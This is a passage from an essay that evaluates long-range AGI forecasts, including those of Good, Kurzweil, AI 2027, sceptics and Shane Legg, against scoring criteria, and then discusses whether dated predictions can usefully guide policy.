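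A forecaster who says in advance what would change their mind can't explain every result away afterwards. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that rival schools of thought negotiate reputational bets and keep score, so that the losers have to admit they lost. The RAND review proposes that people who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider if AI can complete several-week software projects by itself, or if it automates more than half of AI research.

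The first trigger may be close. If METR's trend continues, around May 2027 public models will have a 50% success rate on tasks like METR's that take people two working weeks (80 hours). Proponents also need a trigger. For instance, they might agree to move their forecast dates later if the doubling time for task length rose above a year and stayed there until 2029.

### Four predictions compared

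The table applies the seven questions to Good's 1965 prediction of an ultraintelligent machine, Kurzweil's curve, *AI 2027*, and the claim by sceptics such as Newport that superintelligence is many key innovations away.

| Question | Good, 1965 | Kurzweil's curve | *AI 2027* | "Key innovations are missing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, date and probability? | Yes | Dates, but stated flatly | Yes | No |
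| Mechanism? | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Interim predictions? | A milestone without a date | Yes, many | Yes, many | No |
| Effort or discovery? | Discovery | Assumes effort | Expects AI to make the discoveries | Discovery |
| Survives small changes to history? | No | Only for computing | Partly | Yes, because it has no date |
| Beaten a baseline? | No | Not shown | Not shown | No |
| Open to changing their mind? | Moved his dates | Doubtful | Yes | No test given |

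Good does surprisingly well on the first question, because he defined his machine and gave a deadline and a rough probability. His mechanism was weaker, because nobody had built anything intelligent with the theory of the brain he relied on. His date therefore depended on a discovery, and he didn't show why it should come within 35 years. He also gave no date for his only milestone, the artificial lizard in his 1962 forecast.

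Kurzweil deserves credit for making many interim predictions. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them, allowing two extra years for them to come true. Of the 531 verdicts, 228 (43%) were "true" or "weakly true", and 245 (46%) were "false" or "weakly false". The rest were that a statement couldn't be classified. Armstrong and colleagues thought the result impressive because many of the predictions were specific, but they had no baseline for comparison.

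They were less impressed by how Kurzweil marked himself. A review he commissioned gave him 102 out of 108. A forecaster who sees almost no mistakes in his record has little to learn from, so they advise paying more attention to his model than to his judgement. The part of the model about computing power holds up well. His wider law, which covers the evolution of life as well as technology, would fail if history had gone slightly differently, since one more meteor could have delayed evolution by millions of years. He also never showed how faster computers would become intelligent ones.

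*AI 2027* is the best founded of the four, mainly because it is easy to check. It gave numbers for 2025, later graded its own predictions, and has moved its dates both earlier and later. It also specifies how progress would speed up, with AI taking over coding and then research. Its weakest point is the assumption that automated researchers will quickly find whatever ideas are missing. They might, but the evidence so far covers only a modest speed-up over a short period. A war over Taiwan or a collapse in investment would make the month-by-month scenario wrong, though the underlying argument might still hold with later dates.

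The sceptic's claim is the least well-founded forecast, although it may be true. It has no date or probability, and it would still hold if history had gone differently only because it fits almost any history. Its great strength is that it gives serious weight to discovery.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for the most reasonable testable version of a claim like this. The RAND review describes one, which holds that deep learning will hit fundamental limits and that AGI will need a new paradigm and won't arrive before the 2050s. The best test is whether models trained at a cost of $10 billion or more do well on tasks that are new to them. If they keep failing, the sceptics will have good evidence, and if they succeed, the sceptics should change their minds. A sceptic who put a number on this would do at least as well in the table as Good.

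### Would the criteria have worked in the past?

Armstrong and colleagues applied their own tests to two old cases, and the tests favoured the forecast that turned out to be less accurate. In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer of research at Dartmouth College. They thought ten men could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. The four were the leading experts, they had built working systems, and they divided the problem into sensible parts. Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the field ten years later, was a philosopher with no background in computing, and his criticism was often insulting.

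Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the Dartmouth plan should, by any reasonable measure, have been more reliable than Dreyfus's criticism, but it proved less reliable. They still recommend the tests, but admit that these provide "only weak evidence".

The seven questions would have done a little better, because they give less weight to expertise. The Dartmouth group gave no probability and didn't define a "significant advance". They also relied on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and finding those descriptions required discovery. A careful reader could have noticed all this in 1955, and would have marked Good down for similar reasons in 1965.

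Simon's prediction of a computer chess champion within ten years is harder to recognize as a mistake. He named a clear outcome and a date, explained the mechanism and could point to working programs. Even asking about discovery wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because the method he had in mind, search, is largely what won. His forecast passed most of the tests but was off by thirty years because he underestimated how much effort it would take.

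Dreyfus shows the opposite problem. He gave no probabilities and few dates, so anyone applying the criteria strictly would have dismissed him along with the fantasists. The criteria are better at identifying forecasts we can learn from than forecasts that are true. We also chose them knowing how the old predictions turned out, so we should expect them to fit some of the failures. A fairer test would apply them to forecasts that haven't come due.

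### Shane Legg's date

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg expected AGI by about 2028 long before most people took the idea seriously. TIME reports that in a 2011 interview he gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, and that he says he first made the prediction more than two decades ago.

Legg worded his forecast a little differently in an earlier blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). At the end of 2009, he wrote that for ten years he had predicted "roughly human level AGI" in 2025. When he worked out his probabilities more carefully, 2025 remained the most likely year, but the mean date was 2028. He was 90% sure it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

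Legg's forecast was good by the standards of the time. It had a range and a probability, and he reviewed it every year. He also made a prediction that people could check sooner, that the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10^18 calculations a second by 2020. The fastest machine that year managed a little under half of that, and the first to pass the mark came in 2022, which is a small miss on a trend that rises about a thousandfold each decade. His prediction of an AI boom around 2020 followed by a decade of rapid progress, from an old interview on a fan wiki, Fandom's *Scenario*, has held up well.

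Another of his interim predictions was less accurate. At the end of 2011, he expected that within eight years there would be a "proto-AGI", a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. The nearest match was probably DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could caption images, chat, play video games and control a robot arm, but couldn't process sound. It appeared in 2022, more than two years late.

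A strict reviewer in 2009 would still have rejected Legg's date. He didn't define "roughly human level", and he thought computing power would soon be sufficient, so the date depended mainly on whether anyone could find the right algorithms. His prediction that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived when it did may be right, but it makes the forecast harder to refute, because he could take any denial as confirmation. In a comment on the post, Carl Shulman objected that anyone 90% sure of such a narrow range needed to explain why equally well-informed people disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and AGI, and that those he had asked mostly agreed with him, though he admitted his sample was probably biased.

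If AGI arrives in 2028, the strict marker will have excluded one of the best long-range forecasts anyone has made about technology. But 2028 hasn't arrived yet. No system met most definitions of AGI by the end of 2025, which counts only slightly against a forecast spread over 18 years. Even 2028 won't settle much, since a 50% forecast can't be badly wrong whether or not AGI arrives by then.

His 90% range was the sharper test, because it left only about a 5% chance of a date after 2036. In the 2011 interview, however, he gave a 90% chance of a date by 2050. His best-known date hardly moved, but the range around it became much wider, which made the forecast much harder to prove wrong.

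The forecast's target may also have changed. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg now applies the 50% chance by 2028 to "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which could also do things like invent new scientific theories, three to six years later. In November 2026, he gave minimal AGI before 2028 a provisional 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. "Roughly human level" in 2009 could have meant either, so anyone scoring the old forecast will have to choose which definition to use.

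### Dates without a science

Some researchers think nobody should predict such dates. In *Superintelligence*, a blog post responding to a January 2022 newspaper article, Yoshua Bengio wrote that there was no scientific basis for predicting the pace of AI. Research can get stuck for decades, as physicists have in trying to unify the forces of nature, or leap ahead after a breakthrough such as deep learning. He thinks that the more precise a date looks, the less we should trust it. He was confident that people could build machines smarter than themselves, but much less sure that these could be wildly smarter.

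Bengio is right about precision, because a forecast of a single year with no range implies knowledge that nobody has. But a forecaster who spreads their probability over half a century is stating how uncertain they are, in a form that other people can check and use.

People who make decisions also can't avoid the question. A scheme to monitor large data centres might cost $2 billion and prevent $100 billion of harm if superintelligence arrived by 2035, but otherwise do nothing. It would be worth paying for if the chance of superintelligence by then were above 2%. A government that refused to estimate that chance would still have to accept or reject the scheme, and so would be acting as if the chance were above or below 2%. Bengio himself wanted governments to regulate AI straight away because nobody knew how fast it would advance. That advice is sensible only for someone who thinks fast progress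 has more than a tiny chance.

The RAND review takes a middle position. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and the review recommends that governments prepare for several plausible AGI futures in the same way. This avoids pointless arguments about whether the chance is 20% or 25%. Governments still need rough numbers, because they can't prepare for everything, and calling a future "plausible" already means judging it likely enough to prepare for.

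Some decisions need more precise forecasts than others. Knowing only that the chance of superintelligence by 2035 is between 5% and 50% is enough to approve the monitoring scheme. That range is too wide to decide on a policy that is worthwhile only if the chance is above 30%, and Bengio's warning applies in full there.
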